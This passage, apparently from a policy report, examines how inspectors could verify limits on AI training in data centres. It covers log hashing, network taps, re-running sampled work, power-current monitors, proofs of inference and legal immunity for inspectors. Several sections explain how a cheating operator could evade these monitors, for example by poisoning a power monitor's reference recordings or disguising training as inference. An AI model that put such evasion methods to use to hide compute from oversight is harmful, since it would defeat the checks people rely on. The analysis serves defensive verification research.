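The poor odds in the top row matter less under a cap on large training runs, because ten chips would take centuries to complete the run in the example. To finish within three months, a cheat would have to alter about a quarter of the hall's chips, and a sample of 30 would almost certainly expose that. Ten altered chips could matter if the agreement also banned certain small experiments, and inspectors would need to test about 26,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

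These figures assume that the inspectors choose chips at random and that the examination always detects an altered chip. If it detected only half of the altered chips, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300, with 1% of chips altered, would fall from 95% to 78%. If the examination could not detect a particular alteration at all, increasing the sample size would not help.

### Four log entries

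Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep a database of everything their chips do. Each entry would give the type of work, the user, the model and the number of GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip). Suppose the hall's log for one day has four entries of this sort:

- A: 60,000 chips answered customers' questions.
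- B: 20,000 chips tested finished models.
- C: 15,000 chips trained a small model that the agreement allows.
- D: 5,000 chips stood idle.

In a hash chain, the operator hashes entry A to get h₁, then hashes h₁ together with B to get h₂, h₂ with C to get h₃, and h₃ with D to get h₄. That evening it sends h₄ to the approvers. If it later rewrites entry B, this changes h₂, h₃ and h₄, so an inspector who recomputes the hashes from the altered log gets a different h₄ from the one the approvers hold.

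This check requires all four entries. A real log might have millions, many of them about customers who have nothing to do with the agreement. A Merkle tree lets the inspector check one entry without seeing the others. The operator hashes each entry separately to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get a single value, the root, which it sends to the approvers.

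Suppose the inspector asks about entry C. The operator hands over C and the two hashes d and ab. The inspector hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If the result matches the stored root, C is the entry that the operator recorded that day, and the inspector has not seen A, B or D. Even in a log of a million entries, checking one takes only about 20 extra hashes. Short entries are easy to guess, and anyone could test a guess by hashing it, so the operator has to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing.

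An operator could use both methods by building a tree each day and linking the daily roots in a chain. It should send each root to several approvers, who could then compare the roots they received to check whether the operator had shown them different logs.

### Unaltered but false

A matching root proves that nobody has changed the record since the operator sent the root, but not that the record was true or complete. If the 15,000 chips in entry C were really working on a forbidden model, the root would still match. It would also match if the operator had left a fifth job out of the log. The operator could also edit the day's entries until it sent the root in the evening. Sending a root every hour would leave less time for this, but would not reveal entries that were false from the start.

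Inspectors can look for undeclared work by adding up chip time. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets others verify the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Over 90 days, the 100,000 chips in the hall provide 216 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 56 million, or 26%. If inspectors could confirm how the chips spent more than about three quarters of their time, the remainder would not be enough for a full run in that period.

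A patient operator could, however, spread the run over several periods. Dean and Larsen consider their basic logging method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error at about 6% despite those incentives. If 6% of the hall's work went undetected, that would equal 6,000 chips running full time, enough to finish the run in a little over a year. An accounting method that seems accurate over one quarter may therefore be too imprecise for a decade-long agreement.

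The sums also depend on someone verifying the log entries, which are generated by the operator's own chips. Inspectors can test whether the log is complete only with evidence that the operator did not produce.

### Taps on the cables

A network tap reads the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries data into or out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The operator must then send that data to a facility that checks it while protecting its contents. The operator can't substitute more innocent data, because it would produce a different hash.

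Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the initial cost of taps at the boundary would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or under $500,000 for a $5 billion building. Inspectors would have to confirm on site that every cable leaving the building has a tap and that nobody has opened the taps since they were installed.

Traffic inside the building is harder to monitor. Chips that train a model together exchange most of their data with one another, so a whole training run might send very little across the boundary. Cankaya expects that operators would have to introduce taps on this internal traffic in phases, because there is far more of it. Baker and colleagues note that even with complete recordings, researchers still need a way to confirm from the traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work.

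### Re-running a sample

A checker can test a log entry directly by repeating the work it records. If the log records that a certain model gave a certain answer to a customer, the checker loads that model on another computer, enters the same question and sees whether the same answer comes out. For a permitted training run, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals, and the checker repeats the steps between two of the copies. By the same sampling formula as before, if 1% of the entries are false and re-running an entry always exposes a false one, a checker who re-runs 300 entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

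Two chips can round numbers slightly differently and so produce slightly different results, which complicates the comparison. An ordinary hash would treat even the smallest difference as a mismatch. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed a check, TOPLOC, that tolerates such differences. It computes a compact fingerprint from the numbers inside the model while the model is producing an answer, and similar numbers give similar fingerprints. In their tests on several types of chip, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. They designed it for customers checking whether a hosting company has swapped the model they paid for, and a government trying to defeat the check would have far greater resources than such a company.

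Inspectors may not believe the results if the operator owns the computer that repeats the work, but using the inspectorate's computer would mean the operator has to send its models and its customers' questions to a machine that a rival might control. Harack and colleagues at Oxford propose solving this with a mutually verified data centre. It would repeat only a sample of the work, so it could be much smaller than the halls it served. Both sides could also examine the new building while it was empty, which would allow a far more thorough inspection than in a hall full of running work.

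Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Each side would have to make sure that the other had hidden nothing in the chips, the wiring or the building, and few countries can make advanced chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that does not require both sides to trust the same chip. Powerful processors rerun the calculations, while much simpler devices hash data, compare results and release information. Each side relies only on the simple devices that it has reason to trust. Several different kinds of hardware repeat the same calculation, so a hidden fault in one should make its result differ from the others.

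This seems the more practical of the two ideas, because a state can check a simple device more easily than an advanced AI chip. But it still depends on physical monitoring and on isolating the equipment from outside networks, so inspectors would still be needed. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. One rack is far smaller than a system of 100,000 chips, but other teams could test a working pilot by attacking it.

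### Measuring the current

A chip's electricity use gives inspectors evidence that does not come from the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip and recorded the current while it ran and trained 17 models. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports that a program that learned from these labelled recordings distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen before. It detected only 48% to 88% of training disguised in some ways that its examples did not include, but adding a second test raised the rate to at least 98%.

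Kimpson's own experiment, dated 24 November 2026, trained a program to recognise declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognise forbidden training. Kimpson used one H200 and a small model with 168 million weights, and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features. It learned only from recordings of inference and of the idle chip. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold for flagging a window. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, the program raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows.

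The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate comes from 8.8 hours in which the chip was busy for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of about six an hour on a busy chip. If each of the 100,000 chips in the hall had its own probe, even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several chips.

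An alarm shows only that the current did not look like declared work, which does not prove cheating. Ordinary scientific computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

The method's greatest weakness is the reference, the set of recordings from which the program learns what permitted work looks like. When Kimpson left all recordings of the idle chip out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. That made it useless, but inspectors would at least know something was wrong. A corrupt reference can go unnoticed. If the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the program learns to accept training. In one test, training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold. Detection of one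 hidden run fell from 100% to zero, and no alarms on permitted work revealed the problem. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so a simple test with known training would have suggested that it was working.

Inspectors would therefore have to attend the reference recordings and control what the chip does during them. They would also have to return, because a reference made in a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson adds that the disguises in the experiment did not adapt to the detector, whereas a determined state's disguises would. Power sensing could reduce the number of visits needed between recordings, but an operator who controlled the recordings could make it worthless.

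### Proofs of inference

Cryptography may one day make some re-running unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, presents a prototype called FlashProve. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. Each answer can then come with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced it but reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic says one possible use is checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

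Producing a FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. This is still a large improvement. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), from February, reported that the best existing methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. One H100 chip generated proofs at about 110 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

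These numbers are manageable for an inspection because the operator would not need to prove every answer. Inspectors could pick 300 recorded answers at random. One H100 would need about 47 minutes to produce the proofs, and the inspectors' computer would need about 85 minutes to check them. Proving one answer in every 10,000 would add less than 1% to the operator's computing. The operator would have to commit to its records before it knew the sample, so that it could not choose convenient answers afterwards.

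A proof of inference covers only the answer and the model that produced it, so a hall could supply valid proofs for its customers' answers while training a forbidden model on the same chips. The committed model might also come from forbidden training. The software also needs scrutiny. Anthropic's team proved the main security properties in the proof-checking language Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

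### AI 2040 and its critics

The most ambitious plan for combining these methods is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Existing data centres could keep running finished models but not train new ones. The technical plan would enforce this mainly by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, erasing the chips' memory at regular intervals, and checking what leaves each group by tapping the connections and re-running work.

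The speed limit works because training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Chips that train a large model together must exchange updates to its weights, and an update for a model with a trillion weights takes up about a trillion bytes at one byte per weight. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 million bytes a second would take about 28 hours. A written answer takes up only a few thousand bytes and would pass in under a thousandth of a second. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference. Scher and Thiergart think operators could introduce them with minor changes to existing equipment and without revealing any code, but they warn that training methods increasingly need less communication, so today's limit might have to become stricter.

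Erasing the memory would prevent a group of chips from building up training progress behind its slow connection. After each erasure, the group could load only approved models. Amodo lists memory erasure among the techniques it is still developing, and *Plan A* acknowledges in its suggestions for further work that converting data centres to inference-only use also needs more work.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that under such a system the two governments would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman also argues that monitoring could not give a state a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power had changed. He points out that the plan depends on declaring and converting about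 99% of the world's AI compute, and that many essential systems do not yet exist.

The 99% figure is the most serious of these problems for a visit procedure. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the remaining 1% would be 200,000, twice as many as in the example hall. No check inside a declared building could reveal what those chips were doing. Friedman is also right about trust, though the point applies more to some parts of the system than others. Inspectors can examine monitoring hardware and test it with known work, but they can check that an initial declaration is complete only by searching for chips it left out.

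Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, and think states could eventually build six largely independent ways of verifying compliance, so that one could fail without undermining the others. But they expect that, until research advances much further, a cheating state could get round both the features built into chips and the devices attached to them.

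An agreement signed before then might have to be much blunter. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until better tools allowed them to reopen. Inspectors could check a closed hall far more easily than a working one. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 100 megawatts when busy, and a meter on the supply cable would show whether they were off.

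## Legal immunity for inspectors

In the example visit, inspectors open servers, copy logs and question technicians about unusual jobs. A foreigner who did this without permission could expect to be arrested for spying, and even an invited inspector might fear arrest if the visit went badly for the host. Arms-control treaties therefore give inspectors legal protections that states first worked out for ambassadors. An AI agreement could adopt most of these rules unchanged. The rules on papers and equipment would need more work, because an inspector's laptop could hold a company's most valuable product.

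### What the protections cover

Inviolability protects a person, paper or object from arrest, search or seizure. Article 29 of the Centre for International Law's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) forbids the host state from arresting or detaining a diplomat and requires it to protect the diplomat from attacks by others. Article 30 extends inviolability to the diplomat's home and papers and, with some exceptions, to other property.

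Immunity from jurisdiction keeps a case out of the host state's courts. Under article 31, those courts cannot try a diplomat for any crime, and they can hear civil cases against a diplomat only in certain private disputes over land, inheritance and outside business. A diplomat also does not have to give evidence as a witness.

Functional immunity covers only official acts, while full diplomatic immunity also covers most private ones. Suppose an inspector hits a cyclist while driving back from a private dinner. If she had only functional immunity, the cyclist could sue her. If she had full diplomatic immunity, neither the cyclist nor a prosecutor could take her to court while she was in the country.

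None of these protections gives inspectors a right to enter a building. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention lets diplomats travel freely, except where the host state's laws close or restrict an area for national security, and article 41 requires them to obey local law. A guard who keeps a data centre's gate shut does not violate an inspector's immunity from arrest or lawsuits. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore covers immunity and site access in separate clauses.

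Immunity also does not help an inspector who cannot enter the country. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, and alleged that Russia had refused to admit inspectors, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* (2024). Russia suspended its participation the next month.

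### Five sets of rules

The United Nations' 1946 general convention on privileges and immunities gives ordinary UN officials functional immunity. It also protects "experts on mission", who carry out a task for the UN without being on its staff, from arrest and makes their papers inviolable. They need this extra protection because they may work where local authorities resent them.

The Centre for International Law's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) normally gives IAEA staff functional immunity. While they are inspecting, or travelling to or from an inspection, they also receive the protections of an expert on mission, "so far as is necessary" for the work.

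Part II of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* grants OPCW inspectors the inviolability of diplomats and the immunity in article 31 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, including its exceptions for private disputes. Inspection assistants and observers have the same protection, except that it does not cover observers' samples and equipment.

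Under START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side sent its own citizens to inspect the other, as there was no international inspectorate. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gave near-diplomatic protection to inspectors, the crews who flew them in, and monitors, who stayed at certain sites for long periods.

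| Person | Safe from arrest | Immune from the courts for | Who can waive immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | Yes | Almost all acts | The diplomat's own government |
| UN expert on mission | Yes | Official acts | UN Secretary-General |
| IAEA inspector | While inspecting or travelling to inspect | Official acts | The IAEA |
| OPCW inspector | Yes | Almost all acts | OPCW Director-General |
| START inspector | Yes | Almost all acts | The inspecting state |

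For OPCW and START inspectors, the wide protection lasts from arrival in the inspected state until departure. After that, they keep immunity only for what they did in their official duties. The inspector who hit the cyclist could therefore face charges if she came back as a tourist, but nobody could prosecute her for writing a damaging report. OPCW inspectors are also protected in countries they pass through on the way.

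Waiver means giving up immunity in a particular case so that a court can hear it. Inspectors can't waive their own immunity, because it exists for the sake of the treaty. The IAEA agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to waive immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The chemical weapons annex permits the Director-General to waive immunity but does not require it, and any waiver must be express. Under START the inspecting state decided, and it would have had little reason to waive immunity for an inspector it had sent to spy.

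### Papers, samples and equipment

The verification annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection team's papers, correspondence and records inviolable and lets the team communicate with headquarters in code. Samples and approved equipment are also inviolable, subject to the convention's other rules, which give the inspected state some control over what the team brings in.

The OPCW draws up a list of equipment for its member states to approve. It keeps the equipment in its custody and protects it against alteration. At the point of entry, the inspected state may examine each item in front of the inspectors and exclude anything that does not match the approved description or lacks the right documents. It may also check the identity of the equipment on the way out. This is a reasonable compromise for a chemical detector, because the state knows what the device does and the inspectors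 know that nobody has tampered with it.

A laptop fits these rules less well. The inspected state could compare the hash of the laptop's firmware with that of an approved version, just as inspectors check the firmware on a chip. But when the team leaves, the annex allows the state to check only that it is the same laptop. Its contents are now the team's records, so the state may not read them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive.

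Once copies of the operator's logs became part of the inspection team's records, they would have the same protection as the team's other records. The inspectors need this protection because a state that could seize the copies could destroy evidence of a violation. But the logs might include customers' data and details of secret projects. Inspectors could copy less of this information if they checked single entries against a Merkle root, a hash computed from the whole log.

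Keys are harder to classify. The right to use codes seems to cover the keys that encrypt an inspector's messages, and a key that an approved instrument uses to sign its readings is arguably part of the instrument. Neither argument covers an approver's boot key, but if an inspector copied one, the inviolability of papers could still prevent the police from searching for it. An AI agreement should state that no inspector may carry another party's private key, and should require the approvers to replace any key that might have left its sealed device.

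The IAEA's rules leave room for such terms. Its agreement protects inspectors' papers and codes, but allows the agency and a state to agree on "appropriate security precautions". They could, for instance, limit an inspector's device to 100 megabytes of storage, which is enough for hashes and selected log entries. Copying the terabyte model would then take 10,000 trips.

### The case for immunity, and the case against

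The argument for immunity starts with the inspected state's motive to influence the report. An honest report could seriously harm the state by leading to sanctions or ending the agreement.

The host state also has the means to intimidate inspectors, because its police, prosecutors and judges have power over everyone on its territory. A threat could work without anyone carrying it out. An inspector who expects to return next month might decide not to open a particular server. Other governments reading a favourable report could not tell whether the inspectors had found nothing or had been too frightened to look.

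The last premise is that milder protections would fail. A promise to arrest inspectors only for real crimes protects them little if the inspected state decides what counts as a real crime. Functional immunity, which covers only official acts, has a similar weakness because a state could fabricate a charge of drunk driving. This is the best reason for covering private acts during a visit, as the chemical weapons annex does, but it gives no reason to keep covering them after the visit ends.

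Opponents reply that the same rules would help a spy, because an inspector has technical training, access to a secret building, papers that nobody may search and encrypted communications. Diplomatic immunity has had this problem from the start. According to *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a United Nations history of the treaty, sixteenth-century rulers came to accept that ambassadors were immune from criminal jurisdiction even when suspected of conspiring against them.

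This objection is stronger against protecting equipment than against protecting people. An inspector who is safe from arrest can take away only what she remembers, and she cannot memorise a model's trillion weights. A state can search her laptop without frightening her into changing her report, provided that the inspectorate already has a copy of her findings. An AI agreement could therefore protect inspectors as fully as diplomats while allowing much stricter checks on their devices.

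### UNSCOM and the intelligence services

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Iraq. The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors. They also gave it intelligence, including photographs from a US spy plane, because Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons programmes and UNSCOM had no comparable sources.

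In March 1999, *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's teams over three years and used them to listen to the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM. Some of the equipment was hidden in the system that sent video from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. UNSCOM had separately run its own interception programme to learn how Iraq was concealing weapons. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, said the United States had taken over that programme and used it for its own purposes.

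Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying for the United States and Israel. US officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM gather intelligence, but said they did so to support disarmament and denied using it to undermine Iraq's government. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own ends, including locating Saddam Hussein.

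These accounts differ mainly over purpose and who knew. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and former inspectors with reputations to defend, so the details remain uncertain. But UNSCOM's former head supported part of Iraq's complaint, and few people now dispute that UNSCOM's presence helped the United States intercept Iraqi communications.

If the newspaper's account is right, the most serious failure involved equipment that Iraq could not examine properly and whose function UNSCOM's leaders did not know. An AI inspectorate that accepted monitoring devices from a member state would run the same risk, and the devices would sit beside the network cables of the world's most valuable data centres. Independent engineers would have to take such devices apart before anyone installed them.

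In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return. This may well be a sensible rule for an AI inspectorate too, though it is hard to enforce against an inspector who plans to return to a government job.

Under START, by contrast, the two sides inspected each other. Each assumed that the other's inspectors would report everything they saw, so the treaty protected secrets by limiting what inspectors could see. The United States and China might find this more credible than an inspectorate whose neutrality neither trusts.

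### Vetting, refusal and recall

A state can keep out inspectors it distrusts before any visit. Under the chemical weapons annex, the OPCW sends every member the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. Each state then has 30 days to reject anyone on the list and need not give a reason. It may also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state can no longer remove anyone from the team for that inspection.

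START gave the host much less choice over who could inspect it. Each side could list up to 400 inspectors, and the other could reject one only if that person was under indictment on its territory, or if it had previously convicted or expelled them. Either side could reject the other's monitors simply as unacceptable, perhaps because monitors would stay much longer than inspectors. If an inspector broke the rules of the visit, the host could notify the inspector's side, which had to recall that person promptly.

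States can abuse an unrestricted right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they were about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. Iran replied that its agreement with the agency gave it the right to do this. The chemical weapons annex partly protects against such tactics by allowing the Director-General to take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council if refusals leave too few inspectors.

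AI inspections would be especially vulnerable to states rejecting inspectors. Few people can recognise a subtle alteration to an advanced chip, and many of them have worked for the companies or governments that an inspected state would distrust most. If only 40 people in the world had the necessary skill (an invented figure) and a state rejected 30 of them, a team of six would need most of the remaining ten. START's narrow grounds for rejection would prevent this, but they would also force a state to admit someone it sincerely believed to be a spy. As a compromise, each state could reject a fixed number of people a year without giving reasons.

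Consultation is usually the first step after a suspected abuse. The IAEA agreement goes further than the others by allowing the state to withhold the privilege in question if the dispute continues and a formal procedure finds that the abuse took place, as long as the agency can still do its main work. The state may expel staff for abusing their right of residence in unofficial activities, but not for official acts. Before it expels ordinary staff, its foreign minister must consult the agency's Director General.

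An inspectorate can dismiss an inspector, and the inspector's own country may prosecute. Under the Vienna Convention, immunity abroad does not exempt diplomats from the courts of their home state. The home state can prosecute only if its law covers the offence and its government is willing to use that law. If the government ordered the offence, dismissal and exclusion from future visits may be the only penalties.

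### An inspector copies model weights

Suppose an inspector in the example hall connects an approved laptop to a server and copies a one-terabyte model. At one gigabyte a second, this takes about 17 minutes. A technician notices unusual traffic and tells the guards, who meet the team at the exit.

Under rules like the OPCW's, the guards cannot arrest the inspector or search the laptop, but they can confirm that it is the one the team brought in. The government can complain to the head of the inspectorate, who must investigate. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex (text from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires the Director-General to discipline staff who have broken their duty to protect confidential information, and permits a waiver of immunity in serious cases.

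Once the inspector is home, her immunity covers only official acts. A court might well conclude that it does not cover copying a model, because her instructions did not include this and OPCW inspectors must stay strictly within theirs. The court would still have to get her to appear, and its judgment could not recover the model, which could have been copied many times by then.

Legal penalties may deter an inspector who cares about her career, but they would do little to deter a government that wanted the weights. A device that can't store the weights is better protection. The agreement could also let both sides examine the device's storage together as the inspectors leave, after they have sent a sealed copy of their findings to headquarters. This would depart significantly from the chemical weapons rules, and inspectors would have to be sure that the examination could not erase their evidence.

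### Police arrest an inspector for espionage

Suppose the police arrest an inspector and accuse her of spying. If she has inviolability under article 29, the arrest is unlawful even if the charge is true. The state should release her, present its evidence to the inspectorate and ask for a waiver. It can also object to her taking part in future inspections.

The IAEA's wording is easier for a state to contest because it protects inspectors "so far as is necessary" for their functions, and a prosecutor could argue that spying was never one of them. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a state could remove the protection by choosing what to charge the inspector with.

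Somebody therefore has to decide whether an inspector's act was official. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that national courts must give the greatest weight to the UN Secretary-General's view that a UN expert acted officially, and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. The case arose after companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human-rights expert, over remarks in a magazine interview. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to the view of the head of its inspectorate, though a state that believed this person served its rival would probably resist.

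In a milder case in October 2019, Iran refused an IAEA inspector entry to its Natanz enrichment plant. It said that a detector had reacted to traces of explosives, and it withdrew her accreditation. The IAEA rejected Iran's account and protested that Iran had briefly kept her from leaving the country.

An operator hiding a training run might want an inspector arrested just to stop the inspection. Immunity could secure the inspector's release after a week, but the chips might have new firmware by then. An AI agreement could make such an arrest less useful by requiring that the rest of the team carry on, that a replacement arrive within a day, and that an arrest during a visit count as a refusal of access.

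### A company sues over leaked trade secrets

In the third case, an inspector visits an American company's data hall and tells a foreign competitor how the company connects its chips. The company wants compensation.

A lawsuit against the inspector would have little success, because her immunity covers civil claims unless the inspectorate waives it. The exception for outside business might apply if she sold a secret for her own profit, but article 31 refers to business conducted in the host state, and she could easily wait to sell until she got home. Suing the inspectorate would fare no better, because under the confidentiality annex the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff.

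The OPCW relies mainly on preventing breaches of confidentiality. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows staff to share confidential information only with colleagues who need to know it. A 20-member commission, which first met in September 1997 (OPCW, 1997), handles disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. Member states approved its current rules, the *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission*, in 2013. A company has to persuade its government to take up a dispute.

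The treaty's planners knew this left gaps. Before the OPCW began work, its Preparatory Commission's list of matters to discuss still included compensation for losses and which countries could prosecute a staff member whose immunity had been waived.

The United States filled part of the gap with the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (U.S. Code, *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1999), which lets a company sue the US government over an OPCW inspector's actions. The government cannot claim sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state from lawsuits.

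A company that claims the leak amounted to a taking of its property must notify the government at least a year before filing in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year the government has to seek redress through diplomacy and other channels. In court, the company first has to present enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector took or disclosed its information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. The act also allows ordinary damages claims in the federal district courts.

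If the government loses, US policy is to recover the money. The act imposes sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and on foreign people or companies that knowingly helped with the disclosure. The sanctions include blocking their assets and refusing them bank loans. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president can waive them for national security. Full repayment can end either set of sanctions early. The company may also sue the foreign competitor directly.

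This arrangement is generous to the company and leaves the inspector's immunity largely intact while she works. It also puts the cost on the state that agreed to the inspections, which seems fair because the company had no choice. However, it depends on a government with a large treasury and enough economic power to make its sanctions effective, so a data-centre operator in a small country might get little or no compensation.

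It would be difficult to prove whether an inspection had leaked an AI company's technology. One factor the court must consider is whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, but AI companies constantly match one another's technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A rival that matched the company's design six months after an inspection might have stolen it or developed it independently. Under the 1998 act, once the company had made its initial case, the government would have to prove that no leak had occurred, and it could end up compensating the company for losses caused by ordinary competition.

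The act applies only to chemical weapons inspections. Congress would need to pass a new law for AI inspections, as would every other state whose companies wanted the same protection. OpenJurist's *22 USC 6744* also exempts confidential business information obtained under the convention from public records requests, with some exceptions. An AI law would need a similar exemption, or competitors could request the inspection file from the government.

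### What an AI treaty draft leaves out

One detailed draft of an AI treaty does not address inspectors' immunity. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing against superintelligence, would create an inspectorate called the International Superintelligence Agency. The draft's 15 articles cover training limits, chip registers and challenge inspections, but none protects inspectors from arrest or lawsuits, makes their records inviolable, or specifies who could waive immunity. Its writers describe it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law.

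The draft gives whistleblowers clearer legal protection than it gives inspectors. Parties would have to prevent criminal charges, lawsuits and imprisonment in retaliation for reporting violations, such as a hidden data centre, and offer asylum to whistleblowers who needed it.

A separate agreement could protect inspectors, as one did for the IAEA, whose founding statute left privileges to a later agreement. That agreement applied only to states that accepted it. Putting the basic protections in the treaty itself would be safer for an AI inspectorate, because every state that joined would have to accept them.

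Inspectors might be legally exposed for a long time, because Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect them to need continuing physical access to chips at first. Inspectors who live near a data centre for years would be more like START's monitors than like a team that leaves after two days. START protected the monitors' homes and most of their offices, and exempted the monitors from local taxes.

Under the draft, both the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection must approve the team, and the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but nothing in the draft stops a state from withdrawing its approval after the request arrives. A state with something to hide could spend the 24 hours objecting to inspectors. Adding one sentence with the chemical weapons rule against removing anyone from a team after notification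 would close this loophole.

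## Unannounced access and the right to enter

The agreement must give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, because immunity does not. Existing treaties differ widely in how soon a state must admit inspectors, which sites it must open, and what inspectors may see inside.

### What "anywhere, anytime" claims

Politicians often call a strict inspection right "anywhere, anytime". The phrase refers to which places are open to inspection and how much notice the state and the operator get before a visit. Most people who hear it also assume that inspectors may examine whatever they find inside and that the state cannot refuse. Negotiators settle these four points separately, and often give way on one to gain another. For example, the IAEA can visit some nuclear plants without notice, but its inspectors may go only to agreed points inside them.

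The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers shows how the phrase can mislead. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* notes that the outline announced in April would have required Iran to let the IAEA investigate suspicious sites, which seemed to fit the phrase. Under the final text, the IAEA first had to explain its concerns to Iran, which then had time to answer them.

### Six sets of terms

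Routine nuclear inspections are based on a 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153 (available online from the Federation of American Scientists). States can add a protocol that gives the IAEA "complementary access" to more places. The IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement*, signed with 13 European states and the European Atomic Energy Community, is a typical example.

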